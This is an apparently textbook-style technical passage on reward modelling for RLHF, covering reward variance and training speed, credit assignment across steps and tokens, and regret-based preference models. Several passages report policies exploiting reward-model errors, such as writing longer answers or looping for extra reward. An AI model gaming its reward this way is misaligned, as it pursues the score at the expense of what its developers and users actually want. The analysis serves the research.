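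In 2025, Razin and colleagues proved that these derivatives are small too when reward variance is low. Let Var now be the average reward variance over the training prompts. During training, it can grow no faster than

$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathrm{Var} \le 24\,L^2J^2\,\mathrm{Var}^{4/3}.$$

It follows that Var^(−1/3) falls by at most 8L²J² per unit of time. If the variance starts very low, Var^(−1/3) starts very high and takes a long time to come down, and the policy's parameters barely move in the meantime. The time needed to gain a fixed amount γ of expected reward is therefore at least

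$$t_\gamma \ge \frac{C}{8L^2J^2}\cdot \mathrm{Var}(0)^{-1/3},$$

where C depends on γ and on the strength of the KL penalty. This holds for any reward we might measure, including the target, because a policy that hardly changes can't improve much on anything.

The minimum time depends only weakly on the variance because the power is −1/3. Dividing the variance by 1,000 raises the minimum only tenfold. The bound is also very low in absolute terms, since L² is about 262,000 for an answer of 512 tokens. High variance doesn't guarantee fast training, because the bound is only a minimum.

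The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The constant J covers all of training, so a network whose outputs become much more sensitive to its parameters could leave the slow phase sooner. Razin and colleagues consider this possible in theory but think it didn't happen in their experiments, because initial variance still predicted progress.

They also proved that an accurate reward model can be a much worse choice than an inaccurate one. They assumed a separate parameter for every output, as in the example with three outputs. Their inaccurate model gives a reward of 1 to one good output and close to 0 to all the others, and it ranks those others in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible outputs, it ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. Even so, the policy learns the good output in a time roughly inversely proportional to that output's initial probability, whereas with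 a perfectly accurate model, learning can take arbitrarily long.

In the simplest version of the proof, training with the accurate reward model is slow because all its rewards are tiny, which an engineer could fix by scaling them up. Razin and colleagues note that the proof also works if the accurate model gives a high reward to an output the policy rarely produces. That version is more worrying because the rewards look well spread out even though the ones the policy usually gets are close together.

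Accuracy is enough for *best-of-N* sampling, which generates N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. Only the order of the answers matters here, so a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best one, even if their rewards differ only slightly.

### Five reward models and a flattened target

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues chose an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the target reward. They used it to label pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with answers from many language models. They fitted reward models on 33,135 prompts and trained the policy on a separate 8,284. The policy was the language model Pythia-2.8B, after supervised training on a different set of instructions.

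They fitted five reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss, using on-policy pairs (two answers sampled from the policy itself) for 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of the prompts. The remaining prompts kept their original UltraFeedback answers.

They made a sixth reward model by hand, taking the target reward and multiplying it by 0.001 on half of the prompts. It still ranked the answers to each prompt perfectly, but on the scaled prompts it gave them nearly equal rewards.

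To put all the rewards on one scale, the researchers sampled ten answers to each of 500 prompts. They subtracted each model's average reward over the 5,000 answers and divided by the standard deviation. The table shows each model's resulting reward variance, averaged over prompts, and the share of pairs it ranked correctly.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
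|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Target | 0.256 | 1 | 1 |
| Flattened target | 0.111 | 1 | 1 |

Every model fitted to comparisons had higher reward variance than the target. If fitting comparisons normally flattened the reward, we would expect lower variance.

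The common scale may explain part of the difference. Each reward has a total variance of 1 over the 5,000 answers, so a figure of 0.256 means that about a quarter of the target's variance is between answers to the same prompt and the rest is between prompts. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't train a model to reproduce the differences between prompts, and the researchers also used a small penalty that keeps rewards centered on zero. When a reward varies less between prompts, more of its total variance is between answers to the same prompt.

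The variance also rose with the share of on-policy pairs, which force a model to learn what separates the policy's own answers.

The researchers trained the policy on each reward for six epochs, with three runs per reward. They used RLOO, the version of REINFORCE used in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, but with two answers per prompt instead of four. Training on the flattened target raised the target reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs, training on a comparison-fitted model even worked better than training on the target itself.

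That advantage didn't necessarily last. With enough training on a reward model fitted to comparisons, the target reward leveled off sooner and could start to fall, because the policy began exploiting the reward model's errors. Policies trained on accurate rewards also stayed closer to the starting model for the same target reward.

The next table shows how well each property of the six reward models predicted the gain after one epoch. The figures are Pearson correlations.

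| Property | Gain in the reward used for training | Gain in the target reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.982 | 0.834 |
| Accuracy on the policy's answers | −0.762 | −0.283 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | −0.933 | −0.507 |
| Average of variance and overall accuracy | 0.676 | 0.940 |

The correlation of 0.982 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same change in the policy produces a larger gain when measured with a reward model that has larger gaps between answers. The correlation with the target reward, 0.834, doesn't have this problem, but it is only just statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which requires a correlation above about 0.81 when there are only six models.

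The researchers designed one of the six models, the flattened target, to have perfect accuracy and the lowest variance. The negative correlations for accuracy therefore don't mean that accuracy is harmful.

Four variations of the experiment used a smaller policy, Pythia-1B. Variance was a much weaker predictor of the gain in target reward in all of them.

| Policy and change to the experiment | Correlation for variance | Correlation for variance and accuracy |
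|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, original experiment | 0.834 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B, no other change | 0.409 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, supervised training on the reward models' data | 0.259 | 0.286 |
| Pythia-1B, different target reward | 0.391 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, different normalization | 0.279 | 0.808 |

In the third row, the five comparison-fitted models had nearly the same variance, between 0.685 and 0.755, so differences in variance could predict little. Supervised training had made the policy's answers similar to those in the dataset, and on-policy pairs no longer made much difference. Even the model without them separated the policy's answers well.

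These experiments support using variance together with accuracy more strongly than using variance alone. They provide little evidence on whether comparisons cause flat rewards in practice, because only one of the six models had a lower variance than the target, and that model was not fitted to comparisons. Its variance of 0.111 is a little under half of the target's, about what we would expect if the target reward were nearly flat on half of the prompts.

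### The best reward model depends on the policy

Reward variance depends on which outputs the policy produces, so changing the policy can reverse which of two sets of rewards has the higher variance. In the example with three outputs, rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 gave a larger gradient than 0, 0.01 and 1. If the policy instead gives the outputs probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, the first set of rewards has a variance of 0.17 and a gradient norm of 0.25, while the second has a variance of 0.25 and a norm of 0.30. A policy that often produces the best output learns faster when the rewards for the other two are both close to 0.

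Razin and colleagues tested this with four publicly available reward models and several starting policies. The table shows the gain in target reward after two epochs for three of the policies, with reward variance in brackets.

| Reward model | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.176 (0.405) | 0.280 (0.500) | 0.105 (0.261) |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.148 (0.528) | 0.278 (0.562) | 0.124 (0.323) |
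| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.173 (0.544) | 0.320 (0.600) | 0.097 (0.299) |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.108 (0.549) | 0.274 (0.644) | 0.101 (0.336) |

A different reward model performed best for each policy. On Pythia-1B, the top two were too close to rank, and one of them had the lowest variance of the four. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all three policies and produced the largest gains in its own reward. But it was the least accurate on the policies' answers, and its gains in target reward were the smallest or close to the smallest.

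A public benchmark can't show which reward model suits a given policy, because it tests them all on other models' answers.

Low variance is only one reason a benchmark score can fail to predict the result of training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes how Nvidia trained a family of reasoning models, also found that a higher RewardBench score didn't always lead to a better policy. It attributes this largely to how easily a policy can exploit the reward model. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers. Answer lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

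*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) found a similar gap between best-of-N and PPO. Three reward models did about equally well at picking the best of several answers, but two of them quickly made the policy worse during PPO. This looks like the pattern that Razin and colleagues predict, since best-of-N needs only the order and PPO needs the gaps as well. The paper's explanation, however, is that the policy exploited errors in the two models. (The "variance" in its title is the reward model's uncertainty about a single answer, which is a different quantity.)

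### Choosing prompts by reward variance

The same theory suggests spending less time on prompts where the policy's answers all get the same reward. Most work on this uses tasks such as mathematics, where a program gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, its reward variance is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) uses this variance as an easily computed estimate of how much the policy can learn from a prompt.

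With eight sampled answers per prompt and p = 0.05, all eight are wrong 66% of the time. Algorithms that compare each answer with its group's average then learn nothing from that prompt. At p = 0.5, all eight get the same reward less than 1% of the time.

Leng, Wang and colleagues apply this idea in *MMR1* (2025) to models that reason about images and text. They give each prompt a score that combines p(1 − p) with a measure of how varied the policy's reasoning is. They draw part of every training batch in proportion to this score and the rest at random, so that every prompt can still be drawn. Because the policy changes, they sample new answers and update the scores at regular intervals. They report faster and more stable training and better results on mathematical and logical reasoning.

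Their theoretical argument that higher variance speeds up training is weaker than the one that low variance slows it. They show that the expected gain from one step is at least proportional to reward variance, but only by assuming that the squared gradient is at least some constant times the variance. In the example with three outputs, the ratio of the squared gradient to the variance is 0.46 for rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, but only 0.016 for rewards of 0, 0.01 and 1. The second ratio shrinks toward zero as the best output becomes rarer. The constant can therefore be so small that the guaranteed gain is negligible.

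Measuring variance by sampling many answers takes a lot of compute. In *Internalizing Curriculum Judgment for LLM Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026), the policy instead predicts how much its own attempts at a new problem would vary, given that problem and a few recent ones with their measured variances.

*Learning from Failures* (2026) tested the link between variance and improvement more directly, in small simulated problems. The researchers varied the spread of the rewards and measured the improvement from further training, starting from a policy that had already learned from successful examples. The improvement tracked the reward variance under that starting policy.

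The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives a reason to expect this. When the penalty β is large, the best policy improves on the starting policy by approximately Var/β. In the earlier example with two equally likely answers, rewards of 1 and 0, and β = 1, the best policy gains 0.23, and the approximation gives 0.25. This is a limit on how much the policy can gain, whereas the theorems of Razin and colleagues concern how fast it improves.

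Selecting prompts by reward variance is riskier with a learned reward than with a program that checks mathematics. The program gives different rewards to answers to the same prompt only when some are right and others are wrong. A reward model may also give them different rewards by mistake, as RM-Gemma-2B often did, so selecting high-variance prompts could concentrate training where the reward model is least reliable.

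### Variance that the policy can't use

Some of the variance in rewards may be unrelated to what training can change. *p1* (2026) is about optimizing a *system prompt*, the general instructions that a language model gets before each question. The rewards vary partly because some system prompts are better than others, and partly because the model gives different answers even with the same system prompt. Only the first kind of variation helps find a better system prompt.

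On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, most of the variance was of the second kind, and optimizing the system prompt over the whole 2024 set brought no improvement. The researchers then optimized the system prompt separately for each of ten AIME problems, and the gain rose roughly linearly with the variance between system prompts. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, system prompts made much more difference.

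In ordinary policy training, the parameters affect the answers directly, so this division doesn't apply in the same form. But sampling noise still matters. Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025), in *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, base the learning rate on how large the gradient is compared with the noise in its estimate. They define the signal-to-noise ratio as

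$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\nabla V\|^2}{\text{variance of the gradient estimate from one sample}}.$$

For a batch of N samples, they derive the learning rate

$$\eta = \eta_{\max}\cdot\frac{N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}}{1+N\cdot\mathrm{SNR}},$$

where η_max is the rate they would use without any noise. In their tests on mathematics with a model of 4 billion parameters, this rule improved several existing policy gradient methods.

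The table applies their formula to the three sets of rewards from the first example, with the original probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01. It assumes that the algorithm subtracts the exact average reward.

| Rewards | Reward variance | SNR | Learning rate for 32 samples, as a share of η_max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.067 | 3.7 | 99% |
| 0, 0.01, 1 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 26% |
| 0, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.010 | 7.9 | Over 99% |

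The last two rows have the same reward variance, but their signal-to-noise ratios differ by a factor of about 700. With rewards of 0, 0.01 and 1, nearly all the useful information comes from an output that appears once in 100 samples, so most small batches miss it. When the rewards are 0, 0.2 and 0.3, almost every sample shows which of the two common outputs is better.

An engineer can't fix a flat reward by multiplying it, because the ratio stays the same. Multiplying every reward by 10 makes the reward variance 100 times larger, but it makes the squared gradient and the noise 100 times larger too. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling rewards didn't change the pattern of their results. (Dividing by the standard deviation of each group of answers is different, because it rescales each prompt's rewards by a different amount.) They suggest training reward models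 with a larger margin between answers, or sampling more answers per prompt to reduce the noise, but they leave open which method works best.

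## Which step earned the preference

A judge gives one label to a pair of segments, but an agent in a control task learns from a reward at every step. Fitting the reward model therefore divides the credit for each choice among the steps of a segment, and the labels don't always determine how much credit each step should get.

### A corridor with alternating rewards

Suppose an agent walks down a one-way corridor in four steps. The target reward is 1 for every step, but the reward model has learned rewards of 2, 0, 2 and 0. The corridor contains three two-step segments: steps 1 and 2, steps 2 and 3, and steps 3 and 4. Each segment totals 2 under both sets of rewards. A judge who compares these segments calls every pair a tie, and both sets of rewards fit those ties perfectly.

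The learned rewards differ from the target by +1, −1, +1 and −1. These differences are potential shaping without discounting, with potentials of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0 for the five cells. Most shaping changes how short segments compare, but here every two-step segment starts and ends at the same potential, so the differences add up to zero and the comparisons stay the same.

The whole corridor is worth 4 under both rewards, but learning from single steps works differently. In a control task, PPO's second network predicts the return V(s) from each state. The simplest estimate of a step's advantage is then

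$$r + V(s') - V(s).$$

If the network predicts 0 everywhere at first, the estimates equal the rewards. After the algorithm subtracts their average, they are 0 for every step under the target but +1, −1, +1 and −1 under the learned reward. Training on the learned reward would reinforce whatever leg movements the agent used in steps 1 and 3 and discourage those in steps 2 and 4, even though all four steps were equally good. The error disappears once the network predicts the right returns. These are 4, 3, 2 and 1 under the target and 4, 2, 2 and 0 under the learned reward, and the network may take longer to fit the second sequence because it is uneven.

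With discounting, the agent can even learn the wrong policy. Suppose it can choose at the start between this corridor and another one that pays 1.02 per step. With γ = 0.9, the target returns are 3.44 and 3.51, so the other corridor is better. Under the learned rewards, the first corridor is worth 2 + 0.81 × 2 = 3.62, so the agent chooses it. The labels don't rule this out if the judge adds up the rewards in a clip without discounting, as the usual loss assumes.

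Comparing segments of several lengths removes this freedom. Under the learned rewards, steps 1 to 3 total 4 and steps 2 to 4 total 2, so the reward model predicts that a Bradley–Terry judge prefers the first three steps 88% of the time. Under the target, the two segments tie. The choice of lengths needs some care, because in a longer corridor the alternating rewards would also cancel over four or six steps.

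The ambiguity is also smaller if the agent can do more than walk forward. If it could wait in a cell for a reward of 0, stepping into the second cell and waiting there would total 1 under the target reward and 2 under the learned reward, so two-step comparisons would reveal the difference. The worst case is a long one-way corridor, where comparisons of 25-step clips, the length Ibarz and colleagues used on Atari, could not detect any pattern added to the reward that repeats every 25 steps and sums to zero.

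### What longer clips change

One-step clips avoid having to divide credit among steps, but each label then covers very little behavior. Christiano and colleagues tried single frames on the robotics tasks, with 700 program-generated labels, and found that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to match the results from longer clips.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports that, in general, longer clips helped significantly more per clip and significantly less per frame. This makes sense because a longer clip shows the judge more behavior, but a choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information however long they are, and that bit is spread over more steps.

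Clip length also affects how easily people can compare clips. People spent most of their time on very short clips working out what was going on, while for longer clips the time they needed grew roughly in proportion to length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this proportional relationship held. On Atari, people often found longer clips easier to compare because they gave more context. In Qbert, an agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level, and the researchers suspect that the short clips were confusing.

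### Partial return and regret

So far, the judge has compared segments by *partial return*, the sum of the rewards inside a segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge segments by something else. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal five steps away. In one segment the agent takes two steps toward the goal, and in another it takes two steps away from it. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so a judge who goes by partial return has no preference, but most people would prefer the first.

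Knox and colleagues propose that people judge *regret*, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible decisions. Let V*(s) be the return of the best policy from state s, and let Q*(s,a) be the return of taking action a and then following the best policy. The regret of a segment is

$$\sum_t \left(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right) = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t).$$

A* is the *optimal advantage*, which compares an action with the best one instead of with the current policy's average. It is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. In a deterministic environment, regret also equals V* at the start of the segment, minus the partial return, minus V* at the end.

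In the example, V* is −5 at the start. Two steps toward the goal earn a total reward of −2 and leave the agent three steps away, so the regret is −5 + 2 + 3 = 0. Two steps in the other direction earn the same reward but leave the agent seven steps away, so the regret is −5 + 2 + 7 = 4. If the probability of a preference is the logistic function of the difference in regret, the judge picks the first clip 98% of the time.

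The two models also differ when luck is involved. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win has a high partial return, but it is still a bad decision, so it has positive regret. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their instructions. The regret model also assumes that people recognize good behavior, which is less likely in a task they don't know well.

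### What labels based on regret reveal

Knox and colleagues prove that regret-based labels identify the optimal policies if the dataset contains every pair of segments of a given length infinitely often. The segments with zero regret are exactly those in which every action is optimal, and no other segment beats them. The labels therefore show which actions are optimal in each state, and any reward that fits all the labels must have the same optimal policies as the target reward. The result holds even if the judge never makes a mistake.

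They also prove that partial return lacks this guarantee in three situations. One is a task whose episodes vary in length, where the labels can't determine a constant added to every step's reward. Another is a dataset of one-step segments when the discount factor is unknown, because the total reward of a single step doesn't depend on it.

The remaining situation, in which the judge never errs, can arise even without randomness. Suppose a shortcut ends the run at a cost of 10, while a detour takes two steps that cost 4 each. A judge who compares single steps by their rewards prefers either detour step to the shortcut and calls the two detour steps equal. The judge would give the same answers if each detour step cost 6, even though the detour would then cost 12 and the shortcut would be better. A judge who went by regret would prefer the detour in the first case and the shortcut in the second.

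Skalse and colleagues instead asked how much of the reward itself the labels determine. By that standard, regret does worse in some ways. Shaping leaves every advantage unchanged, so regret-based labels can't distinguish the sparse reward in the earlier corridor from its dense version. In the one-way corridor, every segment has zero regret, so the labels contain no information about the rewards. Neither gap affects which policy is best, but in both cases the labels don't determine how easy the learned reward is to optimize.

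### How people labeled a delivery task

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination paid 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The subjects learned these amounts, drove the van for several episodes, and then judged 40 to 50 pairs of segments each. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

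The average loss on held-out preferences was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the partial return model, compared with 0.69 for always predicting 50%. These losses correspond to giving people's actual answers a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%. Regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because no model can get below 0.69 on a tie.

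Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more. This is stronger evidence that preferences depend on more than partial return, though it doesn't show that people judge segments exactly by regret. The subjects knew the rewards and had practiced the task, so they could estimate future costs better than someone watching an unfamiliar robot.

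The researchers then fitted rewards to these preferences under each model. With about 180 labels or more, both models led to near-optimal policies. With about 18 to 90 labels, the regret model did so more often. These results include a second batch of labels that the researchers collected solely to help the partial return model. Without that batch, its policies did worse than acting at random.

Knox and colleagues calculated the best policy for each learned reward directly instead of training an agent by trial and error. Their experiment therefore shows that the regret model's rewards more often had the right optimum, not that they are easier for an agent to optimize. These rewards are harder to fit because regret depends on the best policy for the reward still being learned, so V* and Q* change with every update. The researchers approximated both using a set of policies prepared in advance,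 which is practical in a small grid but much harder in a large task.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Most engineers use the partial-return loss whatever people actually judge. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, worked out what happens if the labels really come from regret. Both models have the same form:

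$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t \in A} g(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{t \in B} g(s_t,a_t)\Big),$$

where σ is the logistic function. If the judge goes by partial return, g is the reward. If the judge goes by regret, g is the optimal advantage. The fitting procedure is the same in both cases, so with regret-based labels it learns an approximation of A*, which the engineer then gives to the agent as a reward.

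If the approximation were perfect, this mistake would be harmless. The best action in every state would have a reward of 0 and every other action a negative reward, so an agent would get the highest possible return, 0, by always choosing the best action. The optimal policies would therefore be the same as under the target, whatever the discount factor.

Training could even become easier. Using A* as the reward is the same as shaping the target reward with V* as the potential, as with the dense reward in the earlier corridor. Knox and colleagues tested this by training agents with Q-learning in 100 small grid worlds. The agents learned faster from an advantage function fitted to 100,000 regret-based labels than from the target reward, and faster still from the exact advantage.

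This is one way a reward learned from people could be easier to optimize than its target. It fits the earlier result on Enduro, where people rewarded progress toward passing other cars. But it can't explain why the simulated robots did slightly better with 1,400 labels generated by a program, because the program compared partial returns.

A learned advantage function contains errors, and the worst ones involve loops. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. The optimal advantage is 0 for a step toward the goal and −2 for a step away. Comparisons between segments of equal length don't determine a constant added to every step, so the fitted values could be 1.1 and −0.9. These still rank the two actions correctly in every state. But if they are used as the reward, an agent gains 0.2 each time it steps toward the goal and back, so without discounting it will do this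 forever instead of finishing. If every loop has a negative total, an agent that should keep going may end the episode instead.

Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 runs. They compared agents that treated the learned function as a reward against a simpler policy that always takes the action with the highest learned advantage. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better.

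One recommended remedy is to extend segments past the end of an episode, with the agent staying in the final state at a reward of 0. Comparisons that include these added steps help determine the constant. In experiments, this moved the highest learned value in each state much closer to 0, but not all the way. Christiano and colleagues had avoided most of the problem by removing variable-length episodes from their tasks.

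If the labels come from regret, it is simpler to skip reinforcement learning and choose the action with the highest learned advantage. Training an agent on the learned advantage only recovers the same policy. The partial-return approach is practical because it often works whether people judge partial return or regret.

### Learning which steps mattered

Another way to divide credit is to let the reward model learn how much each step counts. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, replace the plain sum of rewards in a segment with a weighted sum:

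$$\sum_t w_t\, r_t.$$

Each reward r_t can depend on the segment up to step t, while each weight w_t depends on the whole segment. If a robot drops an object halfway through a clip, the model can put most of the weight on that moment. During reinforcement learning, the agent receives r_t without the weights, because they depend on steps that haven't happened yet.

Kim and colleagues collected human preferences and trained agents on fixed sets of recorded behavior, with eight runs per task. The table shows average scores for three groups of tasks. The standard model rewards each step based only on its state and action. The history-only model also uses earlier steps but doesn't learn weights.

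| Reward used for training | Maze navigation | Locomotion | Robot-arm manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 58.8 | 84.4 | 78.6 |
| Standard model | 20.2 | 62.4 | 72.8 |
| History-only model | 24.3 | 71.0 | 68.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 49.4 | 83.7 | 74.7 |

In the mazes, Preference Transformer closed about three-quarters of the gap between the standard model and the target. History alone helped little there, so the weights probably account for much of the improvement, but the two models also use different kinds of neural network. The benefit was small for robot arms. The locomotion averages depend heavily on one task, where the standard model scored 11.6 (standard deviation 30.3) and Preference Transformer scored 84.5 (standard deviation 4.1).

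In *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) add a second term to the loss of an ordinary reward model. They train a separate network to predict what happens next in the environment, and record how much attention it gives each earlier step. They then divide the segment's predicted total reward among its steps in proportion to this attention. If the total is 6 and three steps get 50%, 30% and 20% of the attention, the targets for their rewards are 3, 1.8 and 1.2. The extra term penalizes the squared difference between the reward model's outputs and these targets.

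In the alternating corridor, equal attention would favor rewards of 1 and 1 over 2 and 0, while the comparisons alone can't distinguish them. With program-generated labels, agents trained this way averaged 20% more reward than agents trained with earlier methods on MetaWorld, a set of robot-arm tasks, and 15% more on a set of locomotion tasks. On MetaWorld, they needed as few as half as many labels to succeed at least 80% of the time.

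The method assumes that the steps useful for predicting the future also decide the preference. It also pushes every reward in a segment toward the same sign, because attention is never negative. A serious mistake in an otherwise good segment therefore gets a positive target, which is large if the mistake receives a lot of attention. Only the comparison loss can correct this, using other segments that contain the same mistake.

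### Learning a policy without a reward model

Since regret-based labels reveal advantages, an algorithm can use them to train the policy directly. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) does this with a standard result about agents that are rewarded for randomness as well as for the task. For such an agent, the optimal advantage of an action is α log π*(a|s), where π* is the best policy and α sets the value of randomness. Substituting this into the regret model gives

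$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_{t \in A}\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t) - \alpha\sum_{t \in B}\log\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big).$$

Training adjusts the policy π until these probabilities match the labels. Suppose π gives the two actions in segment A probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and those in segment B probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5. With α = 1, the predicted probability that the judge prefers A is (0.8 × 0.5)/(0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 67%. If the judge does prefer A, a training step makes the actions in A more likely and those in B less likely.

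Training the policy directly on comparisons requires only supervised learning, so there is no learned reward to optimize. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) describes a version with a KL penalty, in which the log-probabilities are relative to those of a starting policy. The credit problem remains because the log-probability of every action in a segment gets the same weight, so a mistake in a preferred segment becomes more likely along with the other actions. The algorithm can separate good actions from bad ones only by seeing them in many different segments.

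Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, also drop the reward model but keep the policy gradient. Their algorithm works in rounds:

1. Run the current policy and cut its runs into segments of L steps.
2. Draw random pairs of segments, giving earlier ones a higher probability to account for discounting.
3. Ask for many judgments of each pair and convert the proportion of wins into a gap.
4. Use the gaps to estimate which changes would improve the policy, and limit the size of each change as PPO does.

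Assmus and colleagues assume a third account, in which people judge a segment by the rewards inside it plus the rewards they expect the policy to get afterward if it doesn't change. Unlike regret, this doesn't require people to know the best policy. Assmus and colleagues prove that the gradient from segments then equals the ordinary policy gradient up to a constant factor, as long as people's expectations are accurate.

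The analysis also explains why clips can be too short or too long. If the judge watches N steps in total and misjudges the future by at most ν, the error in the estimated value of the policy is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{L}{N}\,\log\frac{2}{\delta}\right)^{1/2} + \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}.$$

With γ = 0.99, lengthening segments from 5 to 50 steps multiplies the first term by about 3.2, because the same N steps make fewer segments. It also reduces the second term from 0.96ν to 0.61ν, because a longer segment leaves less of the future to guess. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the best segment length increased with the number of steps the judge could watch, as the bound predicts.

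SP3O was also compared with three other methods that use no reward model, on three simulated robots with 100 seeds per setting. With the longest runs, SP3O beat the other methods on every robot for at least one of the three segment lengths tested. The other methods compared whole runs, and most got worse as the runs became longer.

Each method showed the judge the same number of steps, except for one that used somewhat fewer, but SP3O got many more answers. In runs of 1,000 steps, 45 pairs of whole runs contain as many steps as 2,250 pairs of 20-step segments. With 50 simulated judgments per pair, each update had 2,250 answers for whole runs and 112,500 for segments. The judge was a program, and its judgments included the actual rewards from the rest of the run, which a person couldn't see. Since none of the methods used a reward model, the experiment doesn't show whether learning without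 one is easier.

### One score at the end of an answer

For language models, the segment is the whole answer, which may contain hundreds of *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that the model produces one at a time. Standard PPO treats each token as an action. It gives the last token the reward model's score and every earlier token a reward of 0.

In a conversation, training on a single reply normally ignores how the reply affects later turns, which is hard to justify if the score is a reward. Knox and colleagues (2023) point out that if people judge regret, as the regret model assumes, the score is already an advantage and takes later turns into account, so maximizing it one reply at a time is correct. This doesn't help with dividing the score among tokens, which they treat as a separate problem.

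Several methods divide the final score among tokens without collecting new labels. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives a larger share to tokens that the reward model attended to more. The total stays the same, which preserves the best policy. Training can still go wrong because policy gradient algorithms usually credit a token only with rewards that arrive at or after that token. If the last word decides the score but all the attention is on the first word, the last word gets no credit.

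*SCAR* (2025) criticizes attention as a rough guide to importance and uses Shapley values instead. Each piece of text gets a reward equal to the average change in score when it is added to different combinations of the other pieces. *RED* (2024) more simply scores the answer after every token and rewards each token with the change in score. If the score is 0.2 for the prompt alone and then 0.5, 0.4 and 1.0 after each of three tokens, the tokens get +0.3, −0.1 and +0.6.

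RED's rule is potential shaping, with the reward model's score of the unfinished answer as the potential. It can penalize a bad token in a good answer, and each token's reward depends only on the text up to that point. But the reward model learned from complete answers, so its scores for half a sentence may be little more than noise.

In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that single tokens are too small to judge. They use ordinary preferences between whole answers to train a reward model that scores short, meaningful stretches of text. Policies trained on these scores were competitive on three benchmarks of instruction following and conversation.

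### Sentences, tokens and stability

In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether finer credit makes training more stable. Their method first divides the score among sentences. To estimate a sentence's influence, it creates up to three versions of the answer, each with one word deleted from that sentence, and measures how the score of the whole answer changes. It then uses a small network, trained along with the policy, to divide each sentence's share among its tokens, and limits how much the tokens' weights can differ.

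The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter language model with PPO and compared the full method with three simpler ones, using three seeds. The table shows the average change in PPO's objective between consecutive measurements, and how far the policy had drifted from its starting point late in training, measured by KL divergence.

| How the score is divided | Change in objective, steps 0–1,000 | Change in objective, steps 5,000–6,000 | Drift, steps 5,000–6,000 |
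|---|---|---|---|
| Not divided | 0.0113 | 0.0111 | 0.0052 |
| Among sentences | 0.0013 | 0.0087 | 0.0062 |
| Among tokens | 0.0062 | 0.0095 | 0.0090 |
| Among sentences, then tokens | 0.0010 | 0.0072 | 0.0084 |

Early in training, dividing the score among sentences reduced the fluctuations by a factor of almost nine, while dividing it among tokens alone reduced them by less than half. Chen and colleagues conclude that dividing credit very finely amplifies the reward model's noise. In tests with higher learning rates, training was also more likely to become unstable when the score was divided among tokens alone.

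However, the numbers are very uncertain. The reported spreads for the first 1,000 steps, 0.013 to 0.034, are larger than any of the averages. The advantage also shrank later, when the full method fluctuated only about a third less than ordinary PPO.

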